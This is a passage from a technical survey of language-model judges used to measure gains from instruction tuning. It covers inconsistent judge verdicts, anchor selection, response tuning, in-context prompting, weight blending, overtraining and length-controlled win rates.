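Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its choice before giving a verdict raised the number of instructions with inconsistent verdicts from 68 to 153 out of 805 for the most closely matched trio. However, the verdicts depended less on the order of the answers. Using a checklist of criteria without an explanation lowered the number of inconsistent cases slightly, from 68 to 64.

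Later judges still give circular verdicts. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found them at a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but used a much broader measure. It compared seven models' answers to each question and counted every answer from which a chain of wins or ties led to another answer and back, unless the whole group was tied. If the judge calls a tie between each answer and the next in a row of seven, but prefers the first to the last, all seven count as inconsistent, although the judge may just be unable to detect small differences.

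Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, with and without the verdicts that caused inconsistency. Leaving those verdicts out cut the smaller judge's inconsistency rate from 64.3% to 50.5% on average, but raised its agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points, to 67.1%. Many of the inconsistencies may therefore have involved answers that people also found hard to choose between.

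*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter rule that Bradley–Terry implies: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C should be at least the higher of those two rates. Every model tested broke the rule more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. One test used gpt-oss-20b's choices in moral dilemmas about who should survive an accident. Such preferences may be less orderly than a model's verdicts on the quality of answers, so the result is a reason for caution about Bradley–Terry but doesn't measure how badly it fails for those verdicts.

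### How much the circles matter

For a base model and its tuned version, the size of the strength gap between them matters more than the overall rate of inconsistency. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains why with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reversing one verdict changes the logarithm of that verdict's probability by exactly the strength gap between the two items. If the gap is close to zero, both outcomes are about equally likely, and a reversal has almost no effect on the fitted strengths. If the gap is 3.35, the reversed verdict is 28.5 times less likely than the expected one, so it is strong evidence of an error and can change the estimate a lot.

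Brocai and Becker checked this with six judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 graded student essays. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on the closest quarter. No full circles occurred with any judge on either set of texts.

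School texts differ from a base model's output, which may go off topic or repeat itself, but the lesson for choosing a judge probably still applies. A judge that sometimes prefers an irrelevant continuation to a proper answer will measure the gain over a weak baseline badly, even if it agrees with people on most close pairs. Failing to separate two good answers may do little harm to that measurement.

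Averaging over many prompts also removes most of the inconsistency. Xu and colleagues found no circles among the 20 models' win rates when they averaged the verdicts over all instructions. One appeared when they reduced the procedure to a single call with the answers in random order. Even the full procedure left smaller discrepancies. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so Bradley–Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. An error of four points would hardly affect a comparison between a base model and a tuned one, but it could reverse the order of two similar tuned models.

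The rankings changed with the choice of anchor. Xu and colleagues obtained 20 rankings by using each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all of them, and pairs of rankings agreed on an average of 61% of the places.

To remedy this, they ran a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, and combined the results with a Bradley–Terry fit. This raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 81.4% with a single anchor to 85.4%. About one point of that gain came from fitting to the judge's probabilities, since a fit to whole wins and losses reached only 84.4%. Length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers, helped more. They raised the single-anchor correlation to 95.0%, and the tournament raised it further to 96.4%.

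A round robin of 20 models needs 190 pairings instead of 19. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a tournament with fewer pairings, which matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar estimated strength. A model joining a leaderboard of 20 is compared with five opponents instead of all 20, and the resulting rankings matched the human ranking almost as well as the round robin's did.

### Why extreme anchors waste prompts

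In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues asked which models make good anchors, since most leaderboards still use just one. They took 22 tuned models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing tasks. Five judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers built a reference ranking from all the pairs and 22 more rankings, each from only the comparisons with one anchor.

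They measured the match between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a τ of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model, with 0.818. The ranking based on Gemma reversed 5 of the 231 pairs, and the one based on o3 reversed 21. τ was low for both the strongest and the weakest anchors, so plotting it against the anchor's own rank gave an upside-down U. The other judges produced the same general shape.

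Comparing two models with an anchor helps to rank them only if their verdicts differ. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Those prompts show that o3 is strong, but they are almost useless for ranking the other 21 models. A very weak anchor has the same problem, because nearly every model beats it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues define an anchor's informativeness as the share of cases in which two models receive different verdicts against it. They count every pair of models on each prompt as a case, and the verdicts have five steps, from a clear loss to a clear win. Even the best anchor, o3 Mini, had an informativeness of only 61%, and o3 had 45%.

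Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment on AlpacaEval with 11 models, and weak anchors did worst. Falcon 40B Instruct, an early tuned model from 2023, had a τ of 0.600, while Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, from the middle of the group, reached 0.964. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview) reached 0.782, and AlpacaEval's default anchor is a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo.

The choice of anchor affected agreement with people about as much as the choice of judge. When the five judges compared every pair of models directly, their correlations with Chatbot Arena's human ranking ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, a difference of 0.18. Switching from the worst anchor to the best raised the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

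### A baseline that loses nearly every comparison

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside anchor where possible. If there is a natural baseline, such as an existing method that a new one should improve on, they advise comparing each system with it directly and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. With three models or fewer and no natural baseline, they advise comparing every pair. For three models this takes three comparisons per prompt, the same as comparing each with an outside anchor. They recommend anchors only for larger rankings, and suggest choosing a middling model, measuring its informativeness on a small sample, and publishing that figure with the results.

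The natural baseline for the judged gain is the untrained base model. Comparing the tuned model with it directly takes one set of verdicts, instead of the two needed when each is compared with an anchor model, and doesn't rely on transitivity or the Bradley–Terry formula. It also avoids the worst effect of a strong anchor, which might beat both models on most prompts and so hide a large difference between them.

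The same baseline is a poor anchor for ranking tuned models. None of the 22 models in the Arena-Hard experiment was a base model, but an untrained baseline that loses nearly every comparison would be an even more extreme anchor than Falcon 40B. Suppose two fine-tuning methods produce models that beat the base model 98% and 99% of the time. On 805 prompts, the base model wins about 16 comparisons against the first and 8 against the second. The difference is substantial in Bradley–Terry terms because the odds of winning double, as they do between win rates of 50% and 67%. But all the evidence for this difference comes from about two dozen prompts, so a few mistaken verdicts could erase it. Comparing the two tuned models directly would use all 805 prompts.

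A direct win rate near 100% is good evidence that tuning improved the answers by the judge's standard, but it is a poor measure of how much. Mean scores can keep rising after the tuned model has begun to win every comparison. If each answer has one score, they also can't produce a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. However, the judge may use the scale unevenly, so a four-point gain is not necessarily twice as large as a two-point gain.

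Another option is to compare both models with one of intermediate quality, such as a checkpoint from early in the fine-tuning. If the intermediate model beats the base model 90% of the time and loses to the finished model 80% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives 36 to 1, which implies that the finished model would beat the base model 97% of the time. Each comparison has a reasonable number of wins on both sides, so neither estimate depends on a handful of prompts. However, the calculation relies on assumptions that a direct comparison avoids, including that the strength gap between two models is the same on every prompt. Running the direct comparison as well can check the result. If it gives 85% instead of 97%, the strength gap is not a reliable summary of these models.

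## How far does a model get with little or no instruction tuning?

One way to get a model between the base and the tuned one is to take an early checkpoint. Another is to leave out the instructions, the variety of tasks, or the training itself. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Their results help to interpret a gain measured by a language-model judge, because a part of tuning can't account for much of the gain if a model does nearly as well without it.

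### Training on the responses alone

In September 2024, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with carefully chosen responses. They then trained fresh copies of the base models on the same responses but replaced every instruction with an empty string, a method they call response tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning raises p(y | x), the probability of a response given its instruction, while response tuning raises only p(y), the probability of the response on its own. The model can still learn what a good answer looks like and where it ends, but the training data doesn't link answers to instructions.

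AlpacaEval's judge compared each model's answers to the 805 test instructions with those of the ordinary LIMA-tuned version of the same model. The length-corrected win rates were 2.4% (Llama-2) and 4.7% (OLMo) for the base models, and 43.3% and 43.7% for the response-tuned models, averaged over five training runs. Hewitt had expected response tuning to produce a nonsense model, and ran the experiment only to confirm that the method didn't work.

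On the Bradley–Terry scale, response tuning closed about 93% of the gap in strength between the base Llama-2 and its tuned version. That figure depends on the base model's fragile 2.4% win rate, but a win rate of 5% would still give 91%.

Hewitt and colleagues tested two simple explanations. The first was that the words "user" and "assistant" in the template's markers might show the model what to do. With the markers changed to A and B, response-tuned Llama-2 still had a 41.8% win rate. The second was that some responses begin by restating the request, which would put the instruction back into the training data. The researchers used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such openings in LIMA. Response-tuned OLMo then had a 43.3% win rate against an ordinary tuned model when both were trained on the edited data, although the results varied more from run to run.

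The researchers' own explanation is that pretraining had already taught the models which answers fit which instructions. They checked how often a model satisfies

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

where y is the proper response to instruction x, and y′ is a good response to some other instruction. The base Llama-2 did so for 80.4% of pairs and the tuned one for 77.4%. The figures for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%. A model that ignored the instruction would score about 50%. So the base model already prefers the right answer to a wrong one, but it gives a higher probability still to text that is no answer at all, such as another question.

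This test is fairly easy because a model could do well just by matching topics. A tiramisu recipe, for example, shares many more words with a request for one than a biography does. The probability of a whole response falls with its length, so a short wrong response can get a higher probability than a long right one, which probably explains some of the failures. The result makes it plausible that base models can identify what an instruction is about, but it doesn't show that they could write a good answer.

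An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran a similar experiment on newer base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They trained them on only the responses from three datasets of between 1,000 and 52,000 examples. Human evaluators found 84% of the answers from the response-tuned Gemma-2-2B acceptable, and 90% of those from Gemma-2-9B. With GPT-4 as judge, the same two models won 37.6% and 40.0% of comparisons with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. When An and colleagues added refusals that explained a safety policy, without the requests that prompted them, the models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on both requests and responses.

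The instructions mattered more when a request was detailed. On InFoBench, which splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after ordinary tuning and 69% after response tuning. One request was for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before each question and separated them with commas.

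### Training on a single kind of task

Response tuning still exposes the model to a wide range of good answers. In a second experiment, Hewitt and colleagues removed this variety by training on pairs of instructions and responses from one narrow dataset, so the responses had the wrong form for most of the test instructions. They again compared the resulting model head-to-head with the LIMA-tuned version of the same model.

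| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games, from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes, from the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python code, from short requests (MBPP) | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems, from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
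| Varied responses without instructions (LIMA) | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

Models trained on four of the five datasets could answer general questions, though not very well. When the researchers asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems replied in prose. The one trained on recipes listed states with hyphens, in the format of its ingredient lists. The mathematics model's answers usually resembled GSM8K solutions only at the end, where it added four hash signs and a number. It used the full GSM8K style when the instruction resembled a GSM8K problem.

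Training on chess games produced almost no instruction following. The chess model answered the question about states, and almost every other instruction, with a game of chess. After this training, Llama-2 won slightly less often than before, and OLMo's small rise was not much larger than the variation between runs. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the cause is that the opening moves hardly vary. Once a model has learned to begin every output with one of a few moves, the most likely continuation is more chess.

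The other four results show that a model can learn to answer from data that covers almost none of what users ask. However, single-task tuning keeps the format of ordinary tuning. Every example still has a request, a marker, a reply and an end, so the model can learn that a reply follows the marker and then stops. The gap between 24% and 43% for Llama-2 suggests that training on varied, well-written answers considerably improves how the judge rates a model's replies.

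### Three hand-written rules

The last of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments removes training altogether. They left the base Llama-2 unchanged and adjusted its probabilities for each next token w, given the text x so far:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x) \propto e^{r(w,x)}$$

The formula multiplies each token's base probability by e to the power of r, the total score that three rules give the token, and then rescales by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. A score of +1 makes a token 2.7 times as likely relative to a token with a score of zero, and −4 makes it about 55 times less likely.

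The first rule gives the end-of-sequence token a score of 15 × i/250 after i tokens of the response. This multiplies its relative probability by 20 after 50 tokens and by about 8,000 after 150. The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers eight, including the angle bracket that begins a template marker and the words "I", "We" and "should", which the base model often relied on to avoid answering. It raises seven, mostly symbols for lists and headings, plus the exclamation mark. The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already in the response, because the base model tended to write a reasonable first sentence and then repeat it with variations.

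With all three rules, the base Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons against the LIMA-tuned version, about as many as the best single-task model. The rate was 16.3% without the fixed token scores and 14.3% without the penalty for repetition. Removing the stopping rule lowered it most, to the 10.4% already mentioned. The three losses add up to 32 points, but the whole adapter gained only 22, so the rules must depend on each other. For example, a model that stops in time but repeats itself until then still loses.

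None of the rules depends on the instruction, so whatever made the answers relevant came from the base model. This is the strongest evidence in the study that pretraining had already taught Llama-2 to connect requests with answers. But Hewitt and colleagues chose the rules and their weights by trial on 56 separate instructions, so the rules reflect some human knowledge of what a good answer looks like. The answers are also modest in quality. The researchers print three and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

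Hewitt et al. doubt that fine-tuning learns these particular rules. They show that a simple change to a base model's probabilities is enough to make it answer, which may be why so many kinds of training have the same effect.

Learning when to stop can take more training than such a short rule suggests. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on models tuned to write long reasoning before their answers. The models ended only 24% of their outputs after one pass through the training data, and about 89% after 32 passes. Even 51,200 different examples were not enough if the model saw each one only once. LIMA's responses are much shorter than these reasoning traces, so the percentages won't apply to LIMA. But a lightly tuned model may have the same trouble stopping as a base model, and a judge might then penalise good content because the response doesn't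 end properly.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can supply some of what tuning teaches without any change to the model or its probabilities. The best-known attempt is URIAL, which Lin, Ravichander and colleagues published in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (December 2023). They first measured how much tuning had changed. They had a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 questions, and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly reflected style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and were most frequent near the start of an answer.

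These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. The base model was always continuing the tuned model's words, so it never had to start an answer or recover from a bad start. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is still about 16 tokens, and any one of them could change the rest of the text. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves, though the other 5% may be very hard to find.

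URIAL's 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant in general terms, then gives three fixed examples of questions and answers. The example answers open warmly, list numbered points and close with a summary. Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the responses to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the responses to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average of all six scores.

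| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, which accounts for almost a third of its total improvement. One of its three examples shows how to respond to someone who wants to torture a friend. The style of the examples also closely matches what the judge scored as clear and engaging. But the improvement went beyond safety and style, since helpfulness rose from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the tuned model's 4.10.

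In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, including its follow-up questions, with GPT-4 as judge. They tested nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had given them access to. Six of the nine appear here.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
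|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on first answers for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. Lin and colleagues had tested both and found the same, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Their overall results differ because Zhao and colleagues added more models, most of which had much better official tuned versions. URIAL's early success may therefore reflect the quality of tuning in 2023 as much as the abilities of base models.

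The tuned version won every time on follow-up questions. URIAL's examples each contain a single question and answer, and adding more of that kind made follow-up answers worse. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71. That is still a point below the tuned model, but the lack of two-turn examples accounted for much of the original gap.

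Zhao and colleagues also found that a base model could get much of URIAL's score without its prompt. The published URIAL code uses greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. (Hewitt and colleagues' third rule does much the same.) With these settings and no examples, the base Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first answers, and URIAL's examples raised this to 6.99. The tuned model scored 8.06, so the prompt closed about a third of the gap. The share was also about a third for Llama-3.1-8B, but it was 91% in Lin and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B. The models and benchmarks differ, so decoding can't explain all of that difference, but a prompt will look more effective if the baseline without it uses poor decoding settings.

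Most of the prompt's effect came from the answers, as in response tuning. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the three questions and left the answers, Mistral scored 6.94, almost as high as with complete pairs. Deleting the answers instead lowered its score to 5.90, and matching answers with the wrong questions lowered it to 5.04. With six examples, the questions mattered more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.98 with answers alone and 7.81 with the pairs, but the researchers had picked the three extra examples for their effect on MT-Bench, and this selection probably favours the pairs.

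Most of the official tuned models were also trained on preferences, so comparisons with them don't isolate the effect of instruction fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer comparison between prompting and fine-tuning, using examples from the same dataset for both. On first answers, Mistral-7B-v0.2 did equally well either way with up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, prompting stopped improving, but fine-tuning kept improving up to the full 4,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Fine-tuning was better on follow-ups for both models, even though the fine-tuning examples included none.

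### Blending the base and tuned models

Judged quality also depends on how much of the tuning a model receives. Developers seldom publish the checkpoints from their tuning runs, so İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, made substitutes by averaging. Let W_B be the base model's weights and W_I those of the tuned model. The blended model has the weights

$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B)$$

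so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the tuned one. They made blends in steps of one eighth for 18 open models, and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a GPT-4 preview on AlpacaEval.

The tuned model, or a blend close to it, nearly always had the highest win rate. But for many of the larger models, the win rate leveled off well before full tuning. Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B came within 1% of the fully tuned models' win rates at λ = 0.625, and Llama-3.3 70B at λ = 0.75. In those models, the last quarter or more of the change in weights barely changed the win rate.

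Reducing the tuning further did lower the judged win rate. İrsoy and colleagues also tested the blends on 21 conventional tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and all 18 models did best on these with λ below 1. Excluding one model whose best setting was the base model itself, the judged win rate at the best setting was 0.9 to 16.6 points below the tuned model's, with a median of 6.5. Llama-2 70B had the largest drop, at λ = 0.25. It had lost almost nothing at 0.625, so most of the loss must occur between those two settings.

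A blend is only a stand-in for a partly trained model. Real training doesn't move the weights in a straight line, so λ = 0.5 does not mean half the training steps or half the data. Many of the official tuned models again had preference training. The strong GPT-4 anchor also shrinks the differences between the smaller models' win rates. The flat stretches are mainly a warning that models with equal win rates can have had quite different amounts of tuning.

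### When pretraining goes on for longer

More pretraining can make a model worse after instruction tuning, an effect that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used the same instruction data to fine-tune OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Before tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily on standard tests as pretraining continued. After tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and about 2% worse on ARC, a science exam, than the one with 2.3 trillion.

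Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to any change. To test it, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to the models with more pretraining. They also worked out why this should happen in a simplified linear network, which learns features one at a time, starting with the largest. Learning the nth feature, of size σ, reduces the pretraining loss by σ². But noise with variance γ² now disturbs this feature as well, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network. The loss after noise therefore changes by at least

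$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

This is negative while the features are large, so more pretraining helps. Once a new feature is smaller than 2dγ², learning it does more harm than good. The small models showed the same pattern when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned them at a fixed learning rate, even though fine-tuning is not random noise.

The effect on judged quality is small, and it is unclear how widely it applies. Springer and colleagues did not find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) revisits OLMo-1B and replaces the abrupt switch from pretraining to instruction tuning with a gradual one. This reduced the damage, and on one of two datasets the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the best result. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on how developers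 tune the model.

Springer and colleagues did not measure the judged gain either. Their judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared each tuned checkpoint with another tuned OLMo-1B, because models this small would all have lost to GPT-4 nearly every time. But their finding makes a small gain on a heavily pretrained model harder to interpret. The baseline may already have been good, or the tuning may have damaged some of what the model knew. Comparing the model's versions from before and after tuning with a common anchor can help distinguish these cases.

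### Does tuning only reveal existing ability?

The 2023 paper LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people. Lin and colleagues consider their token counts strong support for the hypothesis, and Hewitt and colleagues' results also support it.

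Part of the hypothesis is well supported, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024. Neither rules that ignore the instruction nor training on responses alone can supply a relevant answer, so the base models must have been able to connect requests with answers before tuning. An and colleagues suggest that this ability came from question-and-answer threads on sites such as Stack Exchange. Some base models have also seen deliberate instruction data in pretraining, but OLMo-7B-Feb2024, which had none, behaved much like Llama-2.

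The claim that tuning does nothing more than this is much weaker. A 43% win rate is close to parity with a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 1,030 examples, but that model is a low bar compared with official tuned models. Training on complete pairs also helped models meet detailed requirements, and fine-tuned models kept improving with thousands of examples, after prompting had stopped helping. If tuning only switched on a finished ability, most of the improvement should come as soon as the model starts to answer in the right style.

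Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that the extra examples just teach the style more thoroughly. A judge's overall verdict can't settle this, because it combines style and content in one number. A better test would use problems that the base model still fails after many attempts with every reasonable prompt, and check the answers with a program. If the tuned model solved them, tuning would have added more than style.

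Response tuning, which uses the same training data with the instructions removed, is a useful control for measuring a judged gain. It takes about as much compute as the original training run. If the response-tuned copy wins 43% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model, as Llama-2's did, most of the gain over the base model comes from learning what answers look like. A win rate of only 10% would mean that the pairing of instructions with responses matters much more, as it might for a dataset of unusual or highly specific tasks.

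## Which judge biases favour the tuned model?

Much of the gain from response tuning comes from learning what answers look like. This can make a model more useful, but it inflates the judged gain when the judge rewards length, style or a resemblance to its own writing more than the quality of the answer justifies. Position bias and lenient scoring can instead raise the untrained baseline's score.

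### How tuning changes the length of answers

A tuned model learns roughly how long to write from its training responses, so developers can change the length of its answers by changing the data. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, a few months before their tests of URIAL, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on several datasets, including Alpaca, which has 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They also tried keeping only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, a deliberately crude rule. The table gives their results on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the anchor, with lengths in characters.

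| Training data | Average answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 examples | 586 | 2.74% |
| Alpaca, the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 rated highest | 745 | 2.69% |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 2.74% |
| Alpaca, the 1,000 longest | 1,810 | 3.16% |
| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 1,732 | 6.00% |

The answers in the fourth row are three times as long as those in the first, but their win rate is only slightly higher. Direct comparisons, which avoid such a strong anchor, showed a clearer advantage. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the longest responses beat the LIMA model on 46.3% of instructions and lost on 28.3%, although the two models' answers were similar in length.

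Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare this model with the one trained on all of Alpaca, and told them to ignore length. Over 425 preferences, the model trained on the longest responses had a win rate of 71.0%. This suggests that people, as well as language-model judges, favour such answers. Length may still have affected their choices, because people may not be able to ignore it when told to. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) write in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that AlpacaEval at first had no length control because people had shown similar biases in the data its developers examined.

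Two further tests controlled for answer length. In the first, Zhao and colleagues prevented the rival Llama models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. GPT-4 and PaLM-2, a Google model, still preferred the model trained on the longest responses. But a model that has to keep writing may just add padding, so the second test is fairer. It used Mistral-7B, and the model trained on all of Alpaca was asked for a set number of paragraphs. Its answers then averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the model trained on the longest responses. Both judges again preferred the latter, so length can't fully explain their preference, at least for these tuned models.

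Answer length can change a score a great deal. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions under three prompts and compared each set of answers with the model's ordinary ones. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but the model's knowledge was the same throughout. A tuned model that has only learned to write longer answers could gain in the same way over a base model that stops after a sentence.

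*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges but not in the fourth, Skywork, so it makes sense to test a judge for this bias before correcting its verdicts.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how much of each verdict depends on length, and then remove that part. Their formula adds two terms to the gap in strength in the Bradley–Terry model. For a tuned model T, a baseline B and an instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers T's answer is

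$$P(T \text{ wins on } x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$$z = (\theta_T - \theta_B) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_T - \ell_B}{s}\right) + (\psi_T - \psi_B)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the ordinary gap in strength. In the second, ℓ is the length of each answer and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length. Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this pair of models. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

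A joint regression on all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120, first estimates the difficulty of each instruction. A separate regression for each model then estimates its other coefficients, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

The last step is to set the two lengths equal. Since tanh(0) is zero, the length term disappears, and the length-controlled win rate is the average of the remaining predictions over the n instructions:

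$$W^{LC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\theta_T-\theta_B)+(\psi_T-\psi_B)\gamma_x]}}$$

If the strength and instruction terms add up to 0.5 on every instruction, φ is 1, and the tuned model's answers are always one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the raw win rate is 78%. Without the length term, the win rate is 62%. In the experiment with three prompts, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

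The method holds the models, instructions and judge fixed and changes only the difference in length. But it predicts the verdicts on answers of equal length without generating such answers. If a model's longer answers also contain more lists or more correct facts, the length term may capture some of their effect on the verdicts too. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, which uses fairly simple English instructions.

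### When the base model doesn't stop

This correction can fail when the base model keeps generating until the script cuts it off. Suppose it always produces 2,000 tokens, while the tuned model's answers average 300 with a standard deviation of 200. The difference in length is then about 8.5 standard deviations, so tanh is practically −1 on every instruction and the length term is constant. The regression can then estimate only the sum of the length term and the gap in strength, and the split between them depends on how heavily the method penalises large values of φ.

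The length correction can favour the base model if that model continues past the end of its answer only some of the time. Its longest outputs are often its worst, because they repeat themselves or invent new questions. The regression may then attribute their losses to length, and removing the length term would score the base model as if it had stopped in time.

Dubois and colleagues found the opposite problem with answers that were too short. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and of similar length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. A penalty on φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

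A simpler alternative averages the win rate on prompts where the tuned answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. That fails if the base model's output is always longer, since one of the two groups is empty. The published difficulty values don't transfer to an untrained baseline, because they describe how hard each instruction is for GPT-4 Turbo.

Judges may give little credit for the extra length when a model runs on. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the token limit for their best Llama-2 model, its average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, but its win rate fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. It is therefore best to trim any invented turns from the base model's output before applying length control, and to report the raw win rate on the untrimmed output beside the result.

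### Changing the style but not the facts

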